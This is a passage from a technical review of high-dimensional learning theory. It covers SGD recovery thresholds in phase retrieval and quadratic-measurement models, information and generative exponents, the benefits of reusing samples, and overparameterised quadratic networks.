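Kamali and Urbani tracked the mean squared distance to the signal,

Δ = |w − w*|²/N = 1 − 2m + C,

where C is again the squared length of w divided by N. At the start, w has the same length as the signal and an overlap of 10⁻⁴, so Δ is almost exactly 2. The recovery time is the time at which Δ falls below 0.15. The step size η was 0.1 throughout.

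All the algorithms took longer to recover the signal as α decreased, and SGD was consistently faster than gradient descent. Kamali and Urbani fitted the power law τ ≈ τ₀ |α − α_c|^(−z) to the recovery times for each batch fraction.

| Batch fraction b | Fitted threshold α_c | Step per selected measurement, η/b | Noise strength, η(1 − b)/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient descent) | 2.28 | 0.1 | 0 |
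| 0.2 | 2.26 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last column estimates noise strength in the same way as for phase retrieval, where ordinary SGD had a value of only 0.01 in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests why SGD can have a large effect here without a persistent batch.

These thresholds apply only to descent from an almost uninformed start. A spectral method would find information about the signal at much lower α. It would sum the measurement matrices, each multiplied by its label, and divide by N. The resulting matrix has a spike of strength α in the direction of the signal, plus Gaussian noise with σ² = α/2. By the BBP condition, its top eigenvector becomes informative when α > √(α/2), or α > 0.5. At α = 1.84, that eigenvector has an overlap of about 0.85 with the signal.

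### How a power-law fit works, with invented data

The reliability of the fitted thresholds depends on the extrapolation. Suppose an experiment gives the following recovery times, which are invented and follow a power law with threshold 2 and exponent 2, apart from rounding.

| α | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented recovery time | 278 | 156 | 100 | 51 | 25 |

One can fit them by choosing a trial threshold α_c and plotting log τ against log(α − α_c). If the trial value is right, the points lie on a straight line with slope −z. The table below gives the best-fitting line for five trial values.

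| Trial threshold | Best exponent z | Largest error in a recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.37 | 3% |
| 1.9 | 2.19 | 2% |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | below 1% |
| 2.1 | 1.81 | 2% |
| 2.2 | 1.61 | 5% |

Raising the threshold by 0.1 lowers the exponent by about 0.2, and the fit hardly changes. If the recovery times are accurate only to 2 percent, any threshold between 1.9 and 2.1 is acceptable.

Measuring the recovery time at α = 2.2 would distinguish between thresholds of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, for which the fits predict times of about 1,740, 2,500 and 5,190. But a run of 2,500 units would be nine times as long as the longest one in the data. In DMFT, it would need about 80 times as much memory, because the tables grow with the square of the running time.

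The choice of fitting range can cause larger errors. A real recovery time includes an early stage, such as the first fall of the loss, whose duration does not diverge at the threshold. Suppose this stage adds 20 units to every time in the example. A power law fitted to the three points farthest from the threshold then gives a threshold of 2.50 and an exponent of 0.89. The three nearest points give 2.16 and 1.42, which are closer to the true values but still wrong.

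A close fit does not rule out this problem. With a threshold of 2.25, a single power law matches all five of the new times to within 2.5 percent. A better check is to drop the points farthest from the threshold and fit again. If the fitted threshold keeps moving, the data are still too far from the true threshold.

### How strong the evidence is

Kamali and Urbani's best evidence is that SGD with b = 0.1 recovers the signal in a finite time at α = 2.28, where the recovery time of gradient descent should diverge according to the fit to its own data. They rely less on the value 1.84, and note that the fit is difficult because their SGD data cover only about a factor of ten in time.

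This argument requires extrapolating only the threshold of gradient descent, for which longer runs were available, and does not depend on the exact threshold of SGD. It would fail only if the true threshold of gradient descent were so far below 2.28 that SGD no longer recovered the signal at that threshold.

The fitted values for SGD are harder to interpret. Reducing b from 1 to 0.2 raises the noise strength from 0 to 0.4 but lowers the threshold by only 0.02. Reducing b further to 0.1 roughly doubles the noise and lowers the threshold by 0.42. The threshold may depend on the noise this abruptly, but the short range of the SGD data could also distort one or both values. Testing more batch fractions between 0.1 and 0.2 would help distinguish these explanations.

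Another limitation is that Kamali and Urbani used a single step size. As η decreases at fixed b, ordinary SGD approaches gradient descent, so its advantage should disappear. The value 1.84 therefore applies to SGD with b = 0.1 and η = 0.1, not to SGD in general. They also did not test whether gradient descent would do better with larger steps, such as the effective step of 1 that SGD takes on each selected measurement.

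The overlap starts at 10⁻⁴. While it remains small, it barely affects the errors because it enters their covariance only as a square. The equation for the overlap is then linear, so doubling the initial overlap doubles the overlap at every later time during this stage. If the overlap eventually grows exponentially, a smaller initial value only delays recovery. Starting from 10⁻⁸ would roughly double the time needed for the growth.

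However, the growth could stop after a finite factor, as it does for gradient descent in phase retrieval between its two instability points. A start with overlap 10⁻⁴ could then succeed where one with 10⁻⁸ would fail, and the fitted thresholds would be too low for a truly random start at infinite N. Repeating the calculation with several smaller initial overlaps would show whether this happens. All three algorithms had the same start, but the size of the effect could differ between them.

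The comparison is also by number of steps, although an SGD step at b = 0.1 needs about a tenth of the computation of a gradient descent step.

### A noisy steady state instead of aging

Near its threshold, each algorithm first settles into a state with little or no correlation with the signal. This state later becomes unstable, and the algorithm then recovers the signal. The first stage differs between SGD and gradient descent.

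Gradient descent ages, as it does in the spiked matrix-tensor model. This means that, for a fixed interval t, the candidates at times s and s + t become more similar as s increases.

Once its noise dominates, SGD stops aging and, according to Kamali and Urbani, reaches a stationary state in which the correlation depends only on the interval t. The candidate keeps moving at the same average rate, however long the run has lasted. The noise can sustain this motion because the labels are not yet fitted, so different batches pull the candidate in different directions. The motion stops only at the signal, where the noise vanishes, as in phase retrieval.

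Urbani compares SGD with driven and active matter, in which a constant supply of energy keeps the particles moving. In the classification problem that Mignacco and Urbani studied, the stationary state of SGD had a higher effective temperature when the step size was larger. This is another reason to expect the recovery threshold to depend on the step size.

The stationary state could make the threshold of SGD less sensitive to how a run begins. Urbani doubts that a general theory of the gradient descent threshold is possible, because there are signs that the long-term behaviour of gradient descent on rough landscapes depends on its early motion. A stationary state that does not depend on the early motion would avoid this difficulty. It would also make a constant growth rate for the overlap more plausible, in which case the choice of 10⁻⁴ would matter less for SGD than for gradient descent.

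For gradient descent, the threshold can be calculated from the Hessian of the threshold states. This method fails for SGD because SGD reaches a stationary state without coming to rest at a minimum, so there is no single Hessian to examine. The calculation would require the probability distribution of the candidates in the stationary state, which is unknown because the noise of SGD depends on where the candidate is. Kamali and Urbani leave this theory for future work.

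### What mathematicians have proved about multi-pass SGD

Kamali and Urbani derived their equations with non-rigorous methods from theoretical physics. The closest theorem is by Gerbelot and colleagues, who use the same random batches and division by b, but for measurement vectors instead of matrices. Their proof splits the data matrix at each step into a part revealed by the earlier iterates and a remainder that behaves like fresh Gaussian noise. The first part produces the memory terms of DMFT. AMP has a correction that cancels such terms, but SGD does not, so the proof must track them.

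Their batches contain a fixed fraction of the data, but in practice batches are usually tiny compared with the data set. Fan and Wang proved DMFT equations for such small batches, including batches of a single measurement. In the limit, the projection of each measurement consists of a Gaussian background plus the lasting effects of the separate kicks it receives at random times, whenever it is in the batch. Over a period in which each measurement is used once on average, about 37 percent are never used, 37 percent are used once, and the rest are used more often.

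A common approximation replaces the kicks with continuous Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. Nishiyama and Imaizumi independently derived the equations for this approximation, and Fan and Wang derived an equivalent version. In linear regression with the squared loss, the approximation gives the same overlap, training error and test error as SGD. For non-linear models, the two generally differ unless the step size is small.

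Fan and Wang illustrated the difference with simulations at N = 10,000 and M = 8,000. They ran SGD and the Gaussian approximation for four passes through the data, then continued both with gradient flow. When the labels were noisy values of a tanh function of the projection, the two methods' overlaps with the signal differed after four passes but became close again under gradient flow. With a sine function, the gap remained, and SGD finished with the higher overlap. The type of noise can therefore affect which minimum the algorithm reaches.

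The theorem of Fan and Wang also suggests a way to make the threshold of SGD less dependent on one step size. Their limit corresponds to lowering b and η together while keeping η/b fixed, which would show whether the threshold settles at a definite value for small batches. The three thresholds that Kamali and Urbani calculated cannot show this, because they kept η fixed, with η/b equal to 1 at b = 0.1.

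None of these theorems covers the quadratic-measurement model, because its data are matrices. The two theorems for small batches also exclude quartic losses. All the theorems require the number of steps or passes to stay fixed as N grows, and Fan and Wang leave the long-time behaviour open.

The limit on time matters less here than for a truly random start, because with a fixed initial overlap of 10⁻⁴, the recovery time at a given α above the threshold does not grow with N. A version of the theorem by Gerbelot and colleagues for matrix data could therefore support the finding that SGD recovers the signal from this start at α = 2.28. It could not establish the threshold itself, because the recovery time diverges there.

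## One-pass stochastic gradient descent and the reuse of samples

The SGD experiments so far used each measurement many times. One-pass SGD, also called online SGD, uses each measurement for only one step, so the number of steps equals the number of samples M. This version is easier to analyse because the current candidate is independent of the next measurement.

When M is proportional to N, sample complexity is reported as a constant ratio α = M/N, such as 1.13 for AMP. Studies of one-pass SGD instead use the term for how fast M has to grow with N, for example as N, N log N or N², and usually ignore constant factors. If M has to grow faster than N, the algorithm has no finite recovery threshold in α.

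### Single-index models and the information exponent

Phase retrieval belongs to a family called single-index models, in which the label depends on the data only through one projection:

y = f(g), with g = x · w* / √N.

The function f is the link function. It is |g| or g² in phase retrieval, and labels may also contain noise.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how the link function f determines how many samples one-pass SGD needs. They assume that the algorithm is given f and minimises the squared difference between y and f(h), where h is the candidate's projection.

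Their analysis uses Hermite polynomials, which begin with 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. For a standard Gaussian variable, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. Scale each polynomial so that its mean square is 1, and write f as a sum of them with coefficients uⱼ. If the projections h and g have correlation m, the average product of their jth polynomials is mʲ. The average loss without label noise is therefore

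2 Σⱼ uⱼ² (1 − mʲ).

The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which uⱼ is not zero. Near the equator, where m is small, the mᵏ term dominates, so k determines how flat the average loss is at a random start.

Small changes to the link function can change k. The function z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so it contains the first Hermite polynomial and has k = 1. Subtracting 3z leaves only the third Hermite polynomial, so k = 3. Phase retrieval has k = 2 for both |z| and z², because the first Hermite coefficient of an even function is zero.

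### How long one-pass SGD takes to leave the equator

The slope of the average loss is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹ near the equator. With a step size of δ/N and the candidate on a sphere of radius 1, each step therefore raises the overlap on average by about

c δ mᵏ⁻¹ / N,

where c is a constant that depends on f. The overlap starts at about 1/√N.

For k = 1, the gain per step is constant, so the overlap m reaches order 1 after about N/(cδ) steps. For k = 2, the gain is proportional to m, so the overlap grows exponentially and reaches order 1 after about N log N/(2cδ) steps. For k = 3, the gain is proportional to m². Solving dm/dt = cδm²/N gives a time of about N√N/(cδ), and the overlap stays close to its initial value for almost all of that time.

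The step size δ also depends on k. The gradient from a single measurement is mostly random in direction, so each step adds a random vector of length about δ/√N. Returning the candidate to the sphere then multiplies the overlap by about 1 − δ²/(2N). For k = 2, the gain and this loss are both proportional to m, and the gain is larger if δ is a small constant. For k = 3 and m = 1/√N, the gain is about cδ/N² and the loss is δ²/(2N√N). The gain is larger only if δ is at most of order 1/√N, and with δ of that order the escape takes order N² steps.

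| Information exponent | Example | Order of samples needed | Value at N = 1,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | N | 1,000 |
| 2 | \|z\| or z² (phase retrieval) | N log N | 6,900 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | N² | 1,000,000 |

For larger k, the same argument gives order Nᵏ⁻¹ samples. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that one-pass SGD succeeds with this many samples, up to logarithmic factors, and fails with fewer. For phase retrieval, their proof of success requires slightly more than N(log N)² samples, and their proof of failure applies below N log N.

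Once the overlap has reached a fixed positive value, order N further samples are enough for any k. In runs at N = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues gave SGD 100 samples per unknown for the link z² and 30,000 for z³ − 3z. For both links, SGD used almost all of its samples to leave the equator. When it started from an overlap of 0.5, it recovered the signal quickly in both cases.

### Phase retrieval with order N log N samples

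Tan and Vershynin removed the extra logarithm for the amplitude loss, (|h| − y)². A label y restricts the signal to two parallel hyperplanes, one for each sign of the projection. With a step size of 1/N, each update of their algorithm moves the candidate to the nearer hyperplane, as in the Kaczmarz method for solving linear equations.

They proved that order N log N samples are enough from any start, including one with zero overlap. The guaranteed probability of success is just under 80 percent for large N. Starts with zero overlap work because the random part of each step gives the candidate some overlap, which the average drift then amplifies. After this stage, the bound on the squared distance to the signal or its mirror image shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(2N) per step. The theorem assumes noiseless labels and measurement vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere.

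Their formula for the drift also gives an estimate of the constant. For a candidate of the same length as the signal and a small overlap m, the average gain per step is

(4/π − 1) m / N ≈ 0.27 m / N.

At this rate, the overlap takes about 1.8 N ln N samples to grow from 1/√N to order 1, or roughly 13,000 at N = 1,000. Reducing the squared distance to 0.02, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.99, takes at most about 8N more samples.

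### Two steps on the same batch

Reusing samples matters greatly for some link functions and little for others. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, trained a single unit on labels from the third Hermite polynomial, with N = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 samples. The unit learned nothing about the signal when each step used a new batch, but had a clear overlap with it after two steps when every step used the same batch.

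They call the mechanism hidden progress. To see how it works, take y = g³ − 3g, N = 1,000 and M = 3,000. Let the unit's output be σ(h), and let its weights start near zero. The first gradient step then makes w proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ. On average, this vector has no component along the signal, because

E[y g] = E[g⁴] − 3E[g²] = 3 − 3 = 0.

Random variation leaves a typical overlap of √(7/N), or about 0.08. Using more samples in this step does not increase it.

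However, the step has changed the projections of the samples it used. Apart from the step size, the projection of sample i is now

hᵢ ≈ yᵢ + contributions from the other samples.

The first term comes from the sample's own contribution to w, since |xᵢ|²/N is close to 1. The other samples' contributions are random, and their sum is about √α times the typical size of a label. The projections therefore have a correlation of 1/√(1 + α) = 0.5 with the labels across the 3,000 samples, while on new samples the correlation would be close to zero.

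In the second step, the part of the gradient that contains the label weights sample i by yᵢσ′(hᵢ). For a new sample, hᵢ is unrelated to the label, so the average gain is again proportional to E[y g] = 0. For a reused sample, hᵢ contains yᵢ. If σ′ has a quadratic term, the weight contains yᵢ³, and E[y³g] = 324. The second step therefore gives w an overlap that does not shrink as N grows.

Keeping only the signs of the large labels is enough to estimate the signal from the 3,000 samples. A label g³ − 3g exceeds 2 in absolute value only if |g| > 2, and it then has the same sign as g. About 137 of the samples have such labels. Adding up their measurement vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its label, gives an estimate with an overlap of about 0.66. One-pass SGD on the original labels needs on the order of a million samples to reach a comparable overlap.

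Dandi and colleagues proved that two gradient steps on the same batch of order N samples are enough for a large class of link functions. This disproved an earlier conjecture that reusing samples could reduce the number needed only to order N^(k/2).

For phase retrieval and other even link functions, they proved that no fixed number of steps on such a batch produces an overlap. The projections come to depend on the labels, but the labels are the same for g and −g, so every transformation of the labels has zero correlation with g. The overlap therefore still has to grow from its random initial value over order log N steps.

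### The generative exponent

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of difficulty called the generative exponent k*, which is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve.

| Link function | Information exponent k | Generative exponent k* |
|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 |
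| \|z\| or z² | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth Hermite polynomial | 4 | 2 |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 |

The generative exponent is at most the information exponent, because leaving the labels unchanged is one of the allowed transformations. The link z² exp(−z²) has an information exponent of 4 because its second Hermite coefficient is zero, and no transformation of the labels lowers the exponent.

For polynomial link functions, k* is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. Damian and colleagues also constructed smooth link functions with arbitrarily large k*. They proved that, when k* is at least 2, two broad classes of algorithms need order N^(k*/2) samples: low-degree polynomials in the data, and algorithms that use only averages over the data with limited precision. An efficient algorithm that first transforms the labels matches this bound, while order N samples suffice with unlimited computation.

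SGD can come close to these limits without an explicit transformation. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, proved that a two-layer network trained with reused batches learns any polynomial link function from order N samples, up to powers of log N. One-pass SGD needs order N^(k*−1) samples when k* is above 2. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, showed that, with suitable settings, taking two consecutive steps on each sample is enough for weak recovery of any polynomial link from order N(log N)² samples.

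*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that very noisy labels can open a large gap between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms find, even when the generative exponent is low.

### Reuse helps only if the steps are large enough

The first step on a sample must change that sample's projection noticeably, or the second step will be almost the same as a step on new data. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, calculated how the benefit depends on the step size. Let s be the size of the change in the projection relative to the label. For the third Hermite polynomial and a suitable activation function, their formula gives a requirement of about

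min(N², N/s²)

samples for s up to 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. At N = 1,000, this is 1,000 samples for s = 1 and 100,000 for s = 0.1. At s = 0.03 it is about a million, and reuse no longer helps.

This formula applies to two steps on each sample. Full-batch gradient flow takes infinitely small steps but uses the same data throughout, so small changes to the projections can add up. Dandi and colleagues therefore expect gradient flow to benefit from reuse as well. But Tsiolis and colleagues note that its best proven bounds still depend on the information exponent, which they find puzzling.

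### Data with unequal variances

All these results assume isotropic data, which vary equally in every direction, but in many real data sets a few directions account for most of the variance. Braun, Loureiro and colleagues studied phase retrieval with Gaussian data whose variance in the ith direction is proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1 (*Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, 2025). They analysed gradient flow on the average loss, which corresponds to unlimited data and very small steps.

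The flow leaves the region of low overlap in a time of order log N, and it does so faster when a is larger. It then converges much more slowly than with isotropic data. Late in the run, the error in direction i obeys

d(wᵢ − w*ᵢ)/dt ≈ −8λᵢ (wᵢ − w*ᵢ),

where λᵢ is the variance in that direction. The time needed to learn a direction is therefore proportional to 1/λᵢ. For a = 2 and N = 1,000, the last direction takes a million times as long as the first.

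The loss is a poor measure of recovery in this setting because it gives little weight to directions with low variance. An overlap weighted by the variances can be close to 1 while most entries of the signal are still wrong. Braun and colleagues therefore also track the mean squared error over all entries, which barely changes until the weighted overlap has nearly converged. The error here falls roughly as a power of time, whereas with isotropic data it falls exponentially after the escape. Because the analysis uses the average loss, it does not give a recovery threshold for a finite data set.

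### Comparing one-pass and multi-pass results

For phase retrieval, the estimate of 1.8 N ln N samples corresponds to α ≈ 13 at N = 1,000 and α ≈ 25 at N = 1,000,000. AMP with a random start also needs order log N iterations, but it uses the same measurements in each, so its threshold stays at α = 1.13. Reusing samples can therefore reduce the number needed by a factor of log N in phase retrieval, compared with a factor of about N for the third Hermite polynomial.

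Comparing growth rates alone can be misleading at realistic sizes. Gradient descent on the quartic loss has a calculated threshold of 13.8, so in the large-N limit it needs less data than one-pass SGD, whose α grows without bound. At N = 1,000 the two values are almost equal, although they are for different losses, and in simulations gradient descent succeeds with much less data than its calculated threshold. Growth rates also leave out the constant, which Chen and colleagues note is needed for a precise ranking.

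The starting point also affects the comparison. Some calculations at infinite N begin with a small but fixed overlap, such as 10⁻⁴. From such a start, one-pass SGD needs only order N samples for every information exponent, which removes the differences that the exponent is meant to measure.

One-pass SGD and training on a fixed data set also test different abilities. One-pass SGD follows the average loss with added noise, and in phase retrieval the average loss has no spurious minima. The main difficulty is the weak slope at the equator. An algorithm that reuses a fixed data set can extract more information from each label, but it can also fit random fluctuations and get trapped in spurious minima. Success in one-pass training is therefore not evidence that an optimiser can escape from such minima.

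One-pass results are most relevant when new samples are easy to obtain or arrive as a stream. Tan and Vershynin point out that the algorithm then needs to store only about N numbers, compared with MN for the full data set. Results at fixed α are more relevant when measurements are scarce and the algorithm can reuse them. Arnaboldi and colleagues argue that strict one-pass training is unrealistic for most machine learning, because practitioners usually go through their data several times and many data sets contain near-duplicates. Even a single pass through such data may therefore provide some of the benefit of reuse.

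## Networks with more hidden units than the problem needs

Kamali and Urbani value planted problems because an optimiser is very unlikely to find their isolated solutions by luck. The main objection to these benchmarks is that the perfect solutions of a large neural network instead form connected sets, and many of them predict new data well. An optimiser that is good at finding isolated points may have no advantage on such a network.

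One can test this objection in phase retrieval by keeping the measurements and labels but replacing the single vector w of the earlier experiments with a network that has many hidden units, although one unit would be enough.

### Why a wide network makes the search convex

The network has K weight vectors w₁, …, w_K, one for each hidden unit. It squares the projection of each unit and averages the results:

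f(x) = (1/K) Σⱼ (x · wⱼ)² / N.

The target is the squared label, y² = (x · w*)²/N, so a network with one hidden unit (K = 1) gives ordinary phase retrieval with the quartic loss. *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, 2020) studies networks with at least N hidden units. At N = 1,000, such a network has at least a million weights for a task with 1,000 unknowns.

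The weights affect the output only through the matrix

A = (1/K) Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ,

because f(x) = xᵀAx/N. The signal corresponds to A* = w*w*ᵀ, and the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ (xᵢᵀ(A − A*)xᵢ)².

This is a quadratic function of A, so it is convex. The difficulty of phase retrieval comes entirely from the restriction on A. With one unit, A must have the form wwᵀ, and the average of two such matrices usually does not have this form. With N or more units, A can be any positive semidefinite matrix (a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues). The average of two such matrices is also positive semidefinite, so the search becomes convex.

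A wide network therefore has no minima with a positive loss. At any point with a positive loss, a slightly different positive semidefinite matrix fits better, and a small change in the weights produces it. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues combined this argument with a general theorem that gradient flow from a random start almost never ends at a saddle, and concluded that the training loss goes to zero at every α.

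### The parameter count behind α = 2

Zero training loss guarantees recovery only if A* is the only positive semidefinite matrix that fits the labels. Excluding matrices with negative eigenvalues makes this possible with far fewer measurements than the N(N + 1)/2 free entries in a symmetric matrix (500,500 at N = 1,000).

Consider first a signal of zero, for which every label is zero. If A has eigenvalues λⱼ and eigenvectors vⱼ, then

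xᵀAx = Σⱼ λⱼ (vⱼ · x)².

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. N measurements are then enough to force A = 0.

For a real signal, the same reasoning applies to the N − 1 directions perpendicular to it, where A* vanishes. Rotate the coordinates so that the signal points along the first axis. The row of A for this axis has N entries. The remaining block has no negative eigenvalues, and the count includes only its N − 1 eigenvalues. The total is

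N + (N − 1) = 2N − 1,

which gives α = 2 at large N. If the labels come from a network with K* units, the same count gives about K* + 1 measurements per input dimension.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues describe this count as heuristic, but for K* = 1 they also state a theorem with the same threshold, α = 2. Below the threshold, matrices other than A* almost certainly fit the labels too. Above it, the probability that A* is the only fit stays positive as N grows. A recovery threshold usually requires that probability to tend to 1, so this result is weaker.

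### Two or three measurements per unknown

The simulations that accompany the theorem used very small problems. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues measured how long gradient descent took to bring the error on new data below 10⁻⁵, and extrapolated to the α at which this time diverges.

| N | Parameter count, 2 − 1/N | Threshold from gradient descent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
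| 8 | 1.88 | 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 16 | 1.94 | 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| 32 | 1.97 | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.8 |

The estimates are close to the count but rise with N, and they do not show where the rise ends.

Results on a related method suggest that it ends at 3. PhaseLift searches the same positive semidefinite matrices for the one with the smallest trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) among those that fit all the labels. *Universality in Learning from Linear Measurements* (Abbasi, Salehi and Hassibi, 2019) shows that PhaseLift needs α = 3 for exact recovery. If A* were the only matrix that fits, PhaseLift would return it, so A* can hardly be the only fit between α = 2 and α = 3, which contradicts the theorem.

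A step in the theorem's proof may explain the conflict. This step considers the one direction in which A can be smaller than A* and counts how the measurement vectors are arranged around it. The count treats this direction as fixed in advance, but the direction depends on the data, and uniqueness requires the argument to hold for all possible directions at once. The value 3 therefore seems better supported at large N.

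The main claim does not depend on which number is right, because the calculated threshold for a single unit with the same loss is 13.8, more than four times as high as 3. The existence of some finite threshold for wide networks is also well supported. *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets* (2020) restates a theorem by Candès and Li that A* is almost certainly the only fit once M is a large enough multiple of N. Together with the convergence of gradient flow, this implies recovery from a random start at a fixed α. No one has proved this for a single unit with the quartic loss.

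### Perfect fits that miss the signal

With too little data, a single unit gets stuck at a positive loss, whereas a wide network fits every label with the wrong matrix. If two positive semidefinite matrices fit all the labels, so does any weighted average of them. The matrices that fit all the labels, including the signal, therefore form one connected set, as the objection assumes for large networks. But most of them make errors on new data.

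For N up to 8, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues computed a path from the end of a gradient descent run to the signal. When there were too few measurements, part of the path had zero training loss but a positive error on new data.

A fast drop in training loss can be misleading. In their simulations, the loss fell exponentially in runs that ended at a wrong solution, but only as 1/t² in runs that found the signal. To recover the signal, the network has to shrink all the eigenvalues of A that A* lacks. The gradient for each weight vector is proportional to the vector itself, so it weakens as the weights shrink, and an unwanted eigenvalue decays only as 1/t. For large N, their analysis of the average loss gives a late-time value of about 1/(16t²), so reaching 10⁻⁸ takes about 2,500 units of time. The signal's eigenvalue emerges much earlier, at about t = log(2N)/6.

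When many solutions fit, the training procedure determines which one the network reaches. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights in the loss, can influence the choice. In this model it penalises the trace of A, which favours matrices with few non-zero eigenvalues. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) calculates its effect for networks with at least N units, when K* and the number of measurements per input dimension both grow in proportion to N. For K* much smaller than N, very weak weight decay gives exact recovery once M reaches 3K*N, while the fit becomes unique only at about M = N²/4. With N = 1,000 and K* = 10, recovery starts at 30,000 measurements and the fit becomes unique at about 250,000.

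(The fit takes so much longer to become unique here because their network subtracts the average output of each unit. The labels then contain no direct information about the trace, and many more matrices fit.)

By their formula, the approach to exact recovery is gradual, with the error on new data at about 31 percent of its uninformed value when M = 2K*N and 9 percent when M = 2.5K*N. Erba and colleagues conclude that the count of K* + 1 measurements per input dimension is wrong when K* is proportional to N, because it can fall below the number of random labels that such a network can fit.

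Starting from very small weights has a similar effect to weight decay. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) proves that a variant of gradient descent started this way finds a nearly correct solution from order N measurements, up to logarithmic factors, if K* is fixed.

### How many units are enough

N hidden units are enough to make the search fully convex, but fewer can remove the local minima that aren't global. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, proved that local search reaches a global minimum of the training loss with √(2M) units. At N = 1,000 and α = 3, this is 78 units instead of 1,000.

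For phase retrieval, even fewer units can be enough. McRae (2025) proved in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization* that, with the quartic loss, a number of units at most logarithmic in N allows recovery from order N measurements. With the amplitude loss, a constant number is enough, as McRae (2025) shows in *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization*. By contrast, according to Cai and colleagues, the amplitude loss for a single unit has spurious minima at every α. The theorems do not determine the constant in the number of measurements, so they give no threshold to compare with 2 or 3.

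Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training of a Shallow Neural Network*, found that when the labels come from several hidden units, a slight excess of units in the trained network is enough for gradient flow on the average loss to recover the original ones. They left the dynamics on a finite data set for future work.

A gradient descent step on a network with K units takes about K times as much computation as a step on a single unit. At N = 1,000, a network with 1,000 units needs less data than a single unit but about 1,000 times as much computation per step. AMP needs less data than either and only as much computation as a single unit.

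### Width and the Hessian at the start

A few extra units also change the curvature of the loss at a random starting point. Annesi and colleagues calculated the Hessian there for the normalised loss, with K fixed as N grows. In most cases, adding units lowers the α at which the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue begins to point partly towards the signal.

For a single unit, each measurement enters the Hessian with the weight 2(3h² − y²)/(a + y²). The random projection h has nothing to do with the signal and only adds noise. A network with many units averages the squares of many such projections, so its output at the start is close to 1 for every measurement. The weight for each unit's own part of the Hessian is then proportional to

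f = (1 − y²)/(a + y²),

which depends only on the label.

The threshold follows from the condition for the BBP transition used earlier, α E[(1 − y²) κ] = 1 with κ = s f/(1 + s f). Because f always stays above −1, the largest allowed value of s is 1, and in this case the edge of the bulk corresponds to that value. Then κ = (1 − y²)/(1 + a). Since E[(1 − y²)²] = 2, the result is

α = (1 + a)/2,

in agreement with the formula of Annesi and colleagues. For a = 1, many units lower the threshold only from 1.13 to 1. For a = 0.1, they lower it from 2.16 to 0.55. As a tends to zero, the threshold approaches 0.5, the lowest value at which any method can work. The weights then become (y² − 1)/y², apart from the sign, and these are exactly the optimal spectral weights at α = 0.5. For K* hidden directions, the threshold is K* times as large.

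### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

In the limit of many units, the BBP transition is always discontinuous, so the eigenvector's overlap with the signal jumps instead of growing gradually from zero. In general, the transition is continuous if the edge of the bulk is sharp, meaning that the density of eigenvalues falls to zero like a square root, and discontinuous if the edge is smooth, meaning that the density falls off exponentially fast.

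A matrix of finite size has too few eigenvalues to fill such a tail. With a sharp edge, the lowest eigenvalue of the bulk typically lies about N^(−2/3) from the edge, which is 0.01 at N = 1,000. With a smooth edge, the distance is of order 1/log N, or about 0.14 at the same size. It is still about 0.07 at N = 1,000,000. (Both estimates leave out constants.)

The eigenvalue for the signal can therefore stand out from the bulk at values of α where the tail would hide it at infinite N. Its eigenvector already overlaps considerably with the signal, so it provides useful information in simulations below the calculated threshold. Annesi and colleagues confirmed this for a single unit, with values of a on both sides of the boundary. The success curves for different N crossed at the calculated threshold when the transition was continuous, but well below it when the transition was discontinuous.

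They extrapolated the squared overlap to zero to estimate where the information disappears completely. This lower estimate always decreased with the number of hidden units, even when the threshold at infinite N rose slightly, as it sometimes did just after the transition had become discontinuous. Extra units should therefore still help in those cases at realistic sizes.

These results concern only the start of the run. Annesi and colleagues leave open how width changes the stability of the minima that gradient descent reaches later.

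### When a trained network starts to learn

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) followed the Hessian during training. The label depends on a few hidden directions and may be noisy. They trained a two-layer network with a fixed number of hidden units by gradient descent on a fixed data set, updating only the weights of the hidden units. The activation function, which each unit applies to its projection, need not be quadratic.

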